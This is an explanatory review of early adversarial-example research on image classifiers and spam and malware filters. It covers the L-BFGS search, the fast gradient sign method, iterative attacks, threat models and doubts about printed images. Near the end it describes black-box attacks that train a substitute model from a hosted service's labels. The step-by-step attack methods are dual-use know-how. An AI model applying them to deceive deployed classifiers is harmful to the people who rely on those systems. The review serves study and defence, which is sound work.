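# Early limits on adversarial examples: model access, digital-only attacks, printing and viewpoint

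## What an adversarial example is and what the attacker was assumed to control

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still interpret it correctly. In the best-known case, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added a faint, noise-like pattern to a photograph of a panda. An image-recognition network had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the change was too small for a person to notice.

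Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), when they found that tiny, calculated changes could make image networks fail. Attacks on simpler models came earlier, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004. For several years it was unclear whether the image attacks mattered outside a laboratory, because the attacker seemed to need the model's internal weights and a way to feed altered pixels straight into it. Printing and photographing an altered image weakened the effect, and nobody knew whether it would survive a change of distance or angle.

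The clause about the person is essential to the definition, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) still includes it in nearly the same form. The clause excludes, for example, the patches of noise that some networks label as a television set, since those have no correct label. Researchers can't ask a person about every image in a large experiment, so they usually limit the size of the change and assume that a small enough change doesn't alter the true label.

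### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier turns a list of numbers into a label. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size for Google's Inception v3 network, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so the list has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 entries. In an image file each entry is a whole number from 0 to 255, but many papers divide by 255 and work between 0 and 1. The network passes the list through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

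Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on an image. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where x is the image, y is the correct class and p(y | x) is the probability the network gives that class. The loss is about 0.01 when this probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how fast the loss changes as each weight increases) and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

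Backpropagation also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, which for an Inception image is 268,203 slopes, one for each colour value. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the attacks as using gradients to update the input, rather than the weights as in training. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (OpenAI, 2017) explains this in plain language with an attacker who takes a picture of an airplane, works out which direction of change raises the probability of "cat", and alters the picture slightly in that direction.

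### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. Let f be the classifier, x an image of m values between 0 and 1, and l a label that the attacker chooses. They looked for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r. One condition requires the chosen label, and the other (the "box constraint") keeps every value within the range of a valid image.

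The awkward part is f(x + r) = l. A label switches abruptly, so it offers no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore put the loss in its place:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

This loss is measured against the attacker's label l, so lowering it makes the network more likely to classify the image as l. The constant c sets how strongly changes to the image are penalised. If c is too high, the change stays tiny and the label may not switch; if it is too low, the label switches but the image changes more than necessary. The search tries several values of c to find a small change that still produces l. For each value, a standard algorithm called box-constrained L-BFGS performs the minimisation, using recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't, so the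 result is approximate and a smaller change may exist.

The approximation was good enough that AlexNet, the leading image network of the time, labeled all the altered pictures shown in the paper "ostrich". The average distortion (the root-mean-square change per value) over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, or roughly 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. On handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.065 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, yet 51% still received the right label. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with different settings or different training data, which later let attackers fool a network without access to its weights.

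### The linear argument and the one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. They used this argument to develop an attack that needed much less computation.

Take a classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Its score is w·x. After a change η the score is

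w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker can change each input value by at most ε. To raise the score the most, the attacker adds ε to each value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each value with a negative weight, so η = ε·sign(w). Every term of w·η is then positive, so with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs.

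Suppose a linear model gives each of the 268,203 values in an Inception-sized image a weight of size 0.01, and each value changes by 1/255, a single brightness level. One value alone shifts the score by about 0.00004. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 268,203 × 0.01 / 255, or about 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically √268,203 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.02. If the score is the log-odds of a class, as in logistic regression, a shift of 10.5 raises the probability of that class from 0.1% to about 97%, while a shift of 0.02 barely changes it. This is why a model can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a far smaller calculated change.

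A deep network isn't linear as a whole, but its designers build it from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Close to a given image, its loss is roughly

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(x, y)

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. This is the same sum as before, with the gradient in the place of the weights, and so it has the same solution:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

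Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation and no search. It changes a pixel with a shallow slope as much as one with a steep slope, because under a per-pixel limit the attacker gains nothing by changing any pixel less than the limit allows.

For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. For handwritten digits, ε was 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 64 brightness levels. This change is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. The linear formula is exact for a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, and that model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

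These results show that a linear attack works, but not that linearity is the cause. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found some support for the linear view. Along a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the logit of the target class changed almost linearly (a correlation above 0.9 on two small-image datasets). *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) has evidence against the strict version. A network of the common type consists of many linear pieces, and the fast gradient direction crossed more boundaries between pieces than random directions did. Both findings can be true, since the logit's slope can change slightly at many boundaries and still stay fairly steady overall.

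Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. They favour superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, and an attacker can change many of them slightly so that the effects of the overlaps add up in one place. They could control superposition directly only in toy models, where vulnerability mostly rose and fell with it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) examines the link and also treats the cause of adversarial examples as unsettled. In both accounts, though, many negligible effects add up to a large one.

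*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* varied ε along the gradient-sign direction and found adversarial examples over continuous stretches of that line, with no sign of isolated points, as the linear view predicts. If that holds generally, an attacker needs roughly the right direction and enough distance, and an altered image might still fool the model after small errors in individual pixels.

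### Many small steps

The fast method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and applies it over the whole distance. By the end of the step the slopes may have changed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, divided the distance into short steps and recomputed the gradient at each one:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))}

Clip keeps each value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. They set α to 1, so each step moved a value by one brightness level. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 for ε = 16.

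This basic iterative method pushes the image away from the correct class without targeting any other class in particular. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the result can be an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a variant that targets the class the network considers least likely for that image, so a dog may be classified as an airplane. The formula is the same, except that the loss is computed for the least likely class and the plus sign becomes a minus, because the attacker now wants to reduce that loss.

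Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, fed directly to Inception v3. The fast method halved accuracy even at the smallest ε, 2, but accuracy fell little further until ε passed 32, and the highest settings made the images unrecognizable to people too. With the least-likely-class method, the network misclassified most images at fairly small ε. They call every output of these methods an "adversarial image", whether or not it fools the network, and their later accuracy figures use the term this way.

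The one-step attack's success rate depends on the attacker's goal. Carlini and Wagner ran one-step and iterative attacks against Inception v3, searching for the smallest ε that worked. Both attacks always succeeded when any wrong label was acceptable, but when the target label was chosen at random, the one-step attack succeeded in 2% of cases and the iterative attack in 99%.

The idea of stepping and pulling back predates 2016. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a paper from a 2013 conference, describes an attack that follows a gradient in small steps and returns the input to the permitted region whenever it leaves it. Projected gradient descent, now a standard attack in robustness research, uses the same loop.

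### How researchers measure a small change

In the fast and iterative methods, the perturbation bound ε limits the largest change to any single value (L∞). Szegedy and colleagues measured the perturbation by its Euclidean length (L₂), which allows a large change in one place if the rest of the image changes little. Papernot and colleagues kept the number of altered inputs (L₀) small. Their attack on handwritten digits produced the chosen wrong label 97.1% of the time and altered 4.02% of the inputs on average, or about 32 of 784 pixels, without restricting each pixel to a small change.

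The same perturbation can be small by one measure and large by another. Changing every value of an Inception image by one level gives an L∞ distance of 1, an L₂ distance of about 518 and an L₀ distance of 89,401, the total number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly. A success rate therefore means little without the measure and bound used. From here on, ε is on the 0 to 255 scale unless stated otherwise.

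By 2016, the limit on how much an image could be changed barely hindered an attacker with full access to the model. Carlini and Wagner could make a classifier assign any chosen label to an ImageNet picture by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

### What the attacker knows, where the attacker acts, what the attacker wants

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cautions that this hypothetical attacker may have no bearing on real ones. Discussions of the early attacks often did not distinguish these parts of the threat model, so "the attacker needs full access" could mean access to the weights or to the camera feed.

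White-box and black-box attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights, and so can compute gradients. NIST's definition also includes the training data, which the attacks above don't need if the attacker has the weights. A black-box attacker has none of this and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Attackers can also have partial knowledge. Papernot and colleagues listed five levels, from an attacker with the training data and the complete network down to one who has only collected some inputs and outputs. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that research still tends to treat knowledge and capabilities as all or nothing.

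Where an attacker can alter the input is separate from how much they know about the model. In a digital attack, the altered file goes straight into the model, which receives exactly the numbers the attacker computed. In a physical attack, the attacker alters a print or an object, and the lighting, lens and distance also affect the numbers the model receives. Someone who knows every weight of a network may still have to work through its camera, while someone who uploads pictures to an online service may control every pixel and know nothing about the model.

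Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. This difference accounts for the entire gap between 2% and 100% for the one-step attack on Inception.

| Attack | Knowledge | Where the change enters | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Full, or limited to the input features, the type of classifier and similar data | Digital | Make a malicious input pass as harmless |
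| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | White-box | Digital | Targeted |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | White-box | Digital | Untargeted |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | Architecture and weights, without the training data | Digital | Targeted |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | White-box in the main experiments | Printed image and phone camera | Untargeted, or aimed at the least likely class |

The work of Biggio and colleagues fits the grid least well. Their classifier had only two classes, legitimate and malicious, so targeted and untargeted attacks were the same. They also tested an attacker who did not have the trained model, so even in 2013 full knowledge was not a universal assumption. This attacker collected similar data, trained a stand-in classifier on it, if possible with labels obtained from the real one, and attacked the stand-in. In their main application, malware in PDF files,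 the attacker was also limited to adding content to a file, because removing it was not feasible.

The column for where the attacker's change enters varies least. Papernot and colleagues classified attacks by goal and knowledge but not by where the change enters, although their introduction imagines a driverless car that fails to stop at a slightly altered stop sign. Kurakin and colleagues wrote in 2016 that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had let the attacker supply the input directly to the model.

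## Why the first attacks looked remote from practice, 2013 to 2016

In 2015, a reader could accept these papers' results and still doubt that the attacks would harm anyone. An attacker seemed to face four obstacles: getting the model's weights, controlling its exact input, making the altered image work after it was printed and photographed, and making it work from different distances and angles. Success at each looked doubtful. If one attack in ten got past each obstacle, and the obstacles were independent, only one in ten thousand would get past all four.

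The multiplication is valid only where all four obstacles are present, and some of the systems people were already attacking involved no printer or camera. The evidence was also much stronger for some obstacles than for others.

### The evidence at the time

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, raised the objection about access in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, an article for the data-science news site KDnuggets. He argued that a spammer can send messages and see which ones Google's filter stops, but is unlikely to obtain the filter and optimise messages against it. Someone who wants to fool face-detection software has the same problem. The objection fit the published attacks on deep networks, which used the target's gradients, but it did not rest on any experiment in which attackers without access had tried and failed. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that some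 altered images fooled a second network. *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* (2016), a blog post by a programming-languages researcher, interprets one of their tests as showing rates of only 5.1% to 8.2%.

The experiments showed that the attacks needed exact input. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a reply to Lipton, Goodfellow explained that the change to the famous panda image applied to the 32-bit numbers inside the computer. It was too small to alter the 8-bit version used for publication, so an ordinary image file would have lost it.

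The idea that camera noise would swamp such fine changes in a printed and photographed image was at first only an intuition. Kurakin and colleagues tested it with an office printer and a phone in mid-2016. That October, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, printed and scanned an image to see how it changed, then imitated the effects in software with a one-pixel shift, some noise, a slight blur and a crop. A network for handwritten digits then correctly read 79.68% of 10,000 adversarial images that had all fooled it before. But these were the weakest attacks that worked, because the experimenters had raised ε for each image only until the label switched.

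For a moving camera, there was an estimate but no experiment. Graese and colleagues assumed that a car films a sign for 30 frames, that the network reads each altered frame correctly 90% of the time, and that errors in different frames are independent. To find the chance of 15 wrong frames, they multiplied the number of ways to choose 15 frames out of 30 by 0.1¹⁵, and gave the answer as about one in a million. The product is 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in six million, so the correct figure would have supported their case more strongly. The assumption of independence matters far more than this error, because successive frames show the same sign with the same alteration from almost the same place, and a change that fools the network in one frame will probably fool it in the next. If the network read either all 30 frames correctly or all 30 wrongly, the chance of it reading them wrongly would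 be 10%.

### Rare, yet close to almost every image

Szegedy and colleagues asked why networks do so well on test images if nearly every image has a misclassified neighbour. They suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable, so a test set hardly ever contains one, yet lie so densely among ordinary inputs that there is one near virtually every test case. They compared adversarial inputs to the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions. There is a fraction between any two points on a ruler, but a point picked at random has zero probability of being one.

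Test accuracy can't reveal errors like these, because it is an average over random draws. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the traditional setting of machine learning as one in which all examples are assumed to be independent and to come from the same distribution. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* records a discussion of this point by a statistics reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. One member remarked that a classifier could misclassify every input in a dense set without changing its average error. The presenter agreed, but thought it would be hard to prove that such a set of "adversarial dogs" exists.

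Attackers compute their perturbations instead of drawing them at random. If each of the 268,203 values in an Inception image moves up or down by exactly ε, the number of possible perturbations is 2²⁶⁸²⁰³, which has more than 80,000 digits. A random choice would never match the one that the fast gradient sign method finds with a single gradient computation. In a separately signed passage of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Goodfellow argues that the fast method's outputs take up no volume in the space of images, yet an attacker can easily exploit them because they are predictable. Security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and hardly at all on their volume.

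The first public reply to the suggestion that adversarial examples are rare was too mild. In KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014), Ran Bi objected that "rare" does not mean never, and worried about such blind spots in security devices and banking systems. This objection treats the errors as accidents that will happen sooner or later, but an attacker can cause them deliberately, so their frequency in ordinary data does not predict their frequency in use.

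The comparison with fractions also fails if taken literally. A network's scores change continuously with the pixel values, so if a wrong class leads at one point, it also leads at every point close enough to it. Each such adversarial example is therefore surrounded by a small region of others, whereas every fraction has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it. In his KDnuggets reply, Goodfellow rejected the idea that adversarial examples occupy small pockets, and mentioned a network that classified roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses with high confidence. That result shows that inputs can be very rare in nature and still fill much of the space an attacker can search, although such noise isn't an adversarial example in the sense used here.

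### How people took the results

Writing from the time only partly supports the idea that everyone dismissed adversarial examples as theory until somebody printed one.

The most sceptical early response was a 2014 position paper by Neocleous and Schizas, *On the Claim for the Existence of “Adversarial Examples”*. They called the claim premature because Szegedy and colleagues had tested only feedforward networks, in which signals travel one way, and had no proof that covered every kind of network. They still took the possible harm very seriously, imagining a driverless car that fails to recognise a person in front of it and a network that wrongly finds cancer in a medical image. They also feared that the problem might hold back neural networks as Minsky and Papert's criticism had in the 1960s. None of their scenarios involved an attacker. The Carnegie Mellon notes likewise discuss high-dimensional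 geometry, stability and human perception at length, but barely touch on who might want to cause an error.

Much of the public argument was about the reputation of deep learning. Goodfellow and colleagues complained in 2014 that people often read the results as a flaw specific to deep networks, although linear classifiers have the same problem. Lipton agreed that nearly all machine-learning methods are vulnerable. He doubted that attackers would have the access they needed, but still thought adversarial examples deserved attention. Goodfellow replied to Lipton by rebutting a list of "myths", presumably because some people believed them. One was that adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice, and another was that an attacker must have access to the model. He granted that such inputs are very unlikely to occur naturally, but said they can occur when there is an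 adversary, such as a spammer.

Graese and colleagues called adversarial examples in text recognition "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". Text-reading software commonly converts a scan to pure black and white before passing it to the network, and this step removed almost all of the adversarial effect. In 2017 Lu and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might also pose little threat to systems with moving cameras.

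People who worked on security had assumed from the beginning that the threat was real. The 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues targeted malware detection, and Papernot and colleagues opened with the example of a driverless car and a stop sign. By February 2017 OpenAI was recommending adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term. Opinion could change within weeks. The blogger who had wondered in September 2016 how an attacker could manage without the model's internals had added an update by mid-November on several papers about exactly that, a little stunned that the post was already out of date.

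The old objections were right about the simplest attacks. In a security talk, Mathis Hammel said these attacks need bit-perfect input and white-box access, and that camera noise, angle, lighting and background disrupt them. He then asked how to build better ones.

### Who can supply the exact input

In some applications, attackers had been able to control the exact input for a decade. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) began with the example of spammers, who were already getting past filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. They pointed out that data-mining algorithms rely on the assumption that the data don't change in response to the classifier, which is false wherever someone gains from the classifier's mistakes.

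They modelled spam filtering as a game. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a contribution from each feature of a message (the log of how much more likely that feature is in spam than in legitimate mail) and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Call the excess over the threshold gap(x). Changing feature i costs the spammer Wᵢ and lowers the total by ΔLOᵢ. The spammer chooses the set of changes that will

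minimise Σ Wᵢ subject to Σ ΔLOᵢ ≥ gap(x)

and goes ahead only if the total cost is less than the gain from getting the message through. To take invented numbers, suppose the gap is 2. Adding one innocent word costs 1 and lowers the total by 1.5, adding another costs 1 and lowers it by 0.8, and disguising the name of the product costs 3 and lowers it by 2.5. The two added words are the cheapest way through, at a cost of 2, and a spammer who earns more than that from a delivered message will add them.

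The problem Dalvi and colleagues studied is very close to the one Szegedy and colleagues posed nine years later, since both look for the smallest change that switches the label. But Dalvi and colleagues measured a change by its cost to the attacker, while the image papers measured its distance from the original. It doesn't matter to a spammer that the recipient can see the added words.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter's parameters. They admitted that this was unlikely in practice but thought the spammer could plausibly make a rough guess. In 2005, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, so the objection about access is older than the attacks on deep networks. Spammers had no such difficulty with the input, because the filter reads the same message the spammer writes.

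Malware detectors are similar, since the attacker writes the file and the detector reads the same bytes. But the attacker can't freely set every number the model receives, because a malicious program must still work after the change. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that the features used in network intrusion detection are highly correlated and constrained. For instance, an attacker can't raise the average packet size while keeping both the number of packets and the total traffic the same. A gradient step that treats each value as independent, as the image attacks do, may produce a combination of values that no real traffic could have.

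Uploaded pictures come closest to the setting of the early papers, and Graese and colleagues explicitly excluded them from their reassuring conclusion. Someone who wants to get past an image filter, or to change the amount on a cheque deposited into their own account, may be able to submit a file directly, so that no scanner or camera disturbs the perturbation.

The assumption that an attacker can supply the network's exact input fails for a camera on a car, because the attacker can reach only the road sign. To supply the exact input, the attacker would have to get between the camera and the network, and a person with that much control over a car's computer could do harm without an adversarial image. The digital success rates of 2013 to 2015 were therefore fairly direct evidence about spam filters and image uploads, but they left open whether the attacks would work on cars.

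### Easier ways to cause the same error

Even if an attacker could overcome every technical obstacle, it was unclear why anyone would bother with a change too small to see. Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, surveyed the work on defences in 2018 and found well over fifty papers with roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input that the model handles correctly and may alter it only within a small bound. They looked for a real product or service where those rules would make sense, and sorted attackers by what they can submit.

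| What the attacker may submit | Example given by Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person could detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and guards |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
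| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Stealth can matter very little, as in the boxing match example. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers put up with the altered picture because they want the stream to stay online.

The stop sign was the most common example in the papers on defences. An attacker who wants cars to run through a junction can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of driverless cars have to allow for missing signs anyway, since some blow down in the wind. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the same comparison and asks why an attack on a machine should have to be invisible to people. For licence plates, Gilmer and colleagues suggest a clear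 spray that overexposes the photograph, so a person reviewing it cannot read the plate either.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attackers who ignored the rules. The best defence for handwritten digits at the time had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. When they altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked, the defended network misclassified every image. Drawing a single line at a random angle across the digit also worked well, taking a median of six tries, and required no access to the weights or the training data. With even less effort, an attacker could submit unaltered images until the model made a mistake. Many defences made this easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images.

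These arguments count against the rule that changes must be small. They do not show that attacks on machine learning are harmless, and an attacker who can ignore the rule is more dangerous. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible attack may be easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. A bag over a stop sign, for example, will probably not stay there long. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the small bound was intended in the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. The hope was that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 they mostly had not.

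### What attackers have done since

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a seminar in July 2022 at which people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in February 2023, they reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

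Researchers obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector detects phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In one month, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that had been known for decades. The results were similar in a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a black-box detector. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

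Real systems also have more parts than the models in the papers. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The verdict takes time to arrive, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

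The absence of gradient attacks in these data does not prove that nobody uses them. The 9,000 pages were the ones the detector was unsure about, so they would not have included a page that a skilled attacker had optimised until the detector confidently passed it. Nor would an incident database include a successful attack that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question in their own title with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their evidence that simple tricks work is stronger than their evidence that gradient attacks are not used.

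*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025) documented more of these simple tricks. It examined 451,000 real phishing sites and the detectors that recognise imitated pages by their look. Some attackers had removed the logo, and others had copied harmless ones. One page showed "facebook" in capitals and in a different font. But the study also found attackers who targeted the models' processing pipelines, so the people behind these sites do adapt to machine learning, whether or not they compute adversarial perturbations.

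Scepticism about practical attacks has held up best in network intrusion detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that earlier reviews had overlooked how deployed models change over time. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense* repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it relied on earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than a new search.

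The most direct reply comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Its main attack uses the gradient to choose which positions in a file to change, then tests candidate changes and keeps the best. An attacker without the gradient could run much the same search by trying random changes. The study assumes that such attackers would work this way and did not observe them doing it. But the gradient mostly shows an attacker where to look first, and an attacker without it could still find the same kinds of errors by making more attempts.

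## From full knowledge of the model to none: transfer and substitute models

An attacker without a model's weights can follow the gradient of a substitute model, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013. The objection about access assumed that such an attacker had no gradient to follow. The attack works if the perturbation transfers, meaning that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. The earliest measurements of transfer were mixed, and people could reasonably read them either way.

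### Borrowed perturbations

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in half and trained three small networks. Two had the same design, with two layers of 100 units followed by ten outputs (written 100-100-10), but learned from different halves. The third had a different design and learned from the first half.

Adversarial examples made for the 100-100-10 network trained on the first half of the data fooled that network every time. They fooled the network with the other design 26.2% of the time, and the 100-100-10 network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. This last network misclassified 2.1% of unaltered test images and 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. Adversarial examples therefore did transfer to a network with separate training data, but they added fewer than four errors per hundred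 images.

Then they lengthened each perturbation without changing its direction, raising its standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale (from roughly 16 brightness levels to 26). The two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the new size still caused only 2.7% errors in the twin. The 5.1% to 8.2% range that the sceptical blogger quoted in 2016 comes from the shorter perturbations. The longer ones gave 22% to 50% for the same four pairings of networks.

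The search for the smallest change that works probably explains much of this. It stops just beyond one network's boundary, so a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify the image correctly. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. The linear classifier that was hardest to fool needed an average distortion of 0.14, and the resulting images fooled a 100-100-10 network 48.1% of the time. Images made for a linear classifier that was easier to fool, with a distortion of 0.062, fooled the same network 2% of the time.

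Perturbations seemed to transfer less well between networks trained on photographs. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, a paper mainly about cropping, took perturbations made for one of three ImageNet networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG) and tested them on the other two. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. When the perturbation was at most slightly visible, the network it was made for kept an accuracy of 10% to 20%, while the others kept 40% to 60% even in the worst case. Luo and colleagues suggested that networks trained on ImageNet may differ from one another more than networks trained on MNIST do. The exact percentages depend on a rough threshold, because they judged by eye, from a few hundred pictures, where a perturbation becomes visible.

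In 2015, then, an outsider could expect some success with borrowed perturbations, but much less than an attacker who had the weights.

### Training a substitute

A network that resembles the target should give better perturbations, but training one normally takes tens of thousands of labelled examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target itself. Their attacker has no information about the target's design or training data, and sees only the label it returns for each image, without any probabilities. The attack goes as follows:

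1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train a network on these labelled pictures. This is the substitute model.
4. Make a new picture from each existing one and add it to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, attack the substitute with a white-box method, and send the results to the target.

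The fourth step is the new part. If the target gave picture x the label y, and F is the substitute's score for that label, the new picture is

x + λ·sign(∇ₓF(x))

with λ = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. This moves every pixel a small distance in the direction in which the substitute's score changes fastest. The target's label for the new picture then gives information about the region where the substitute most needs it. Papernot and colleagues had also tried querying the target with random noise, and the substitutes learned nothing useful from the answers.

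The collection doubles with each round, so 100 starting pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. To limit the number of queries, the attacker can make new pictures from only a random selection of the existing ones in the later rounds. Ten rounds then take 3,600 queries instead of the 102,400 needed for full doubling.

The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The first reached 81.20% accuracy on the test digits and the second 67.00%, compared with 94.97% for MetaMind's model. But adversarial examples made with the first substitute still fooled MetaMind's model 84.24% of the time, and those made with the second 78.72%. An attacker can therefore succeed without an accurate copy of the target, as long as the substitute's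 decision boundaries are in roughly the right places.

Amazon's and Google's services resisted the attack no better. With 800 queries and a simple logistic regression as the substitute, the misclassification rates were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. With 2,000 queries and the refinements to the method, Google's rate rose to 97.72%.

These percentages refuted the strongest form of the access objection, that an attacker must have the weights, but the tasks were very easy for the attacker. All three hosted models classified MNIST digits, and the researchers had trained them by uploading the data through their own accounts. They didn't know what kind of model each service had built, but they knew its exact training data. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, for which the linear argument holds exactly. The perturbation was also large and plainly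 visible, with ε set to 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 77 brightness levels.

Larger perturbations transferred more often, as Szegedy and colleagues had also found. Against a digit classifier on the researchers' own machine, the transfer rate rose from 22.35% at ε = 0.25 to 85.22% at ε = 0.5. A somewhat harder test used a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic signs, also run on their own machine, and the rates at ε = 0.3 were between 64.24% and 69.03%.

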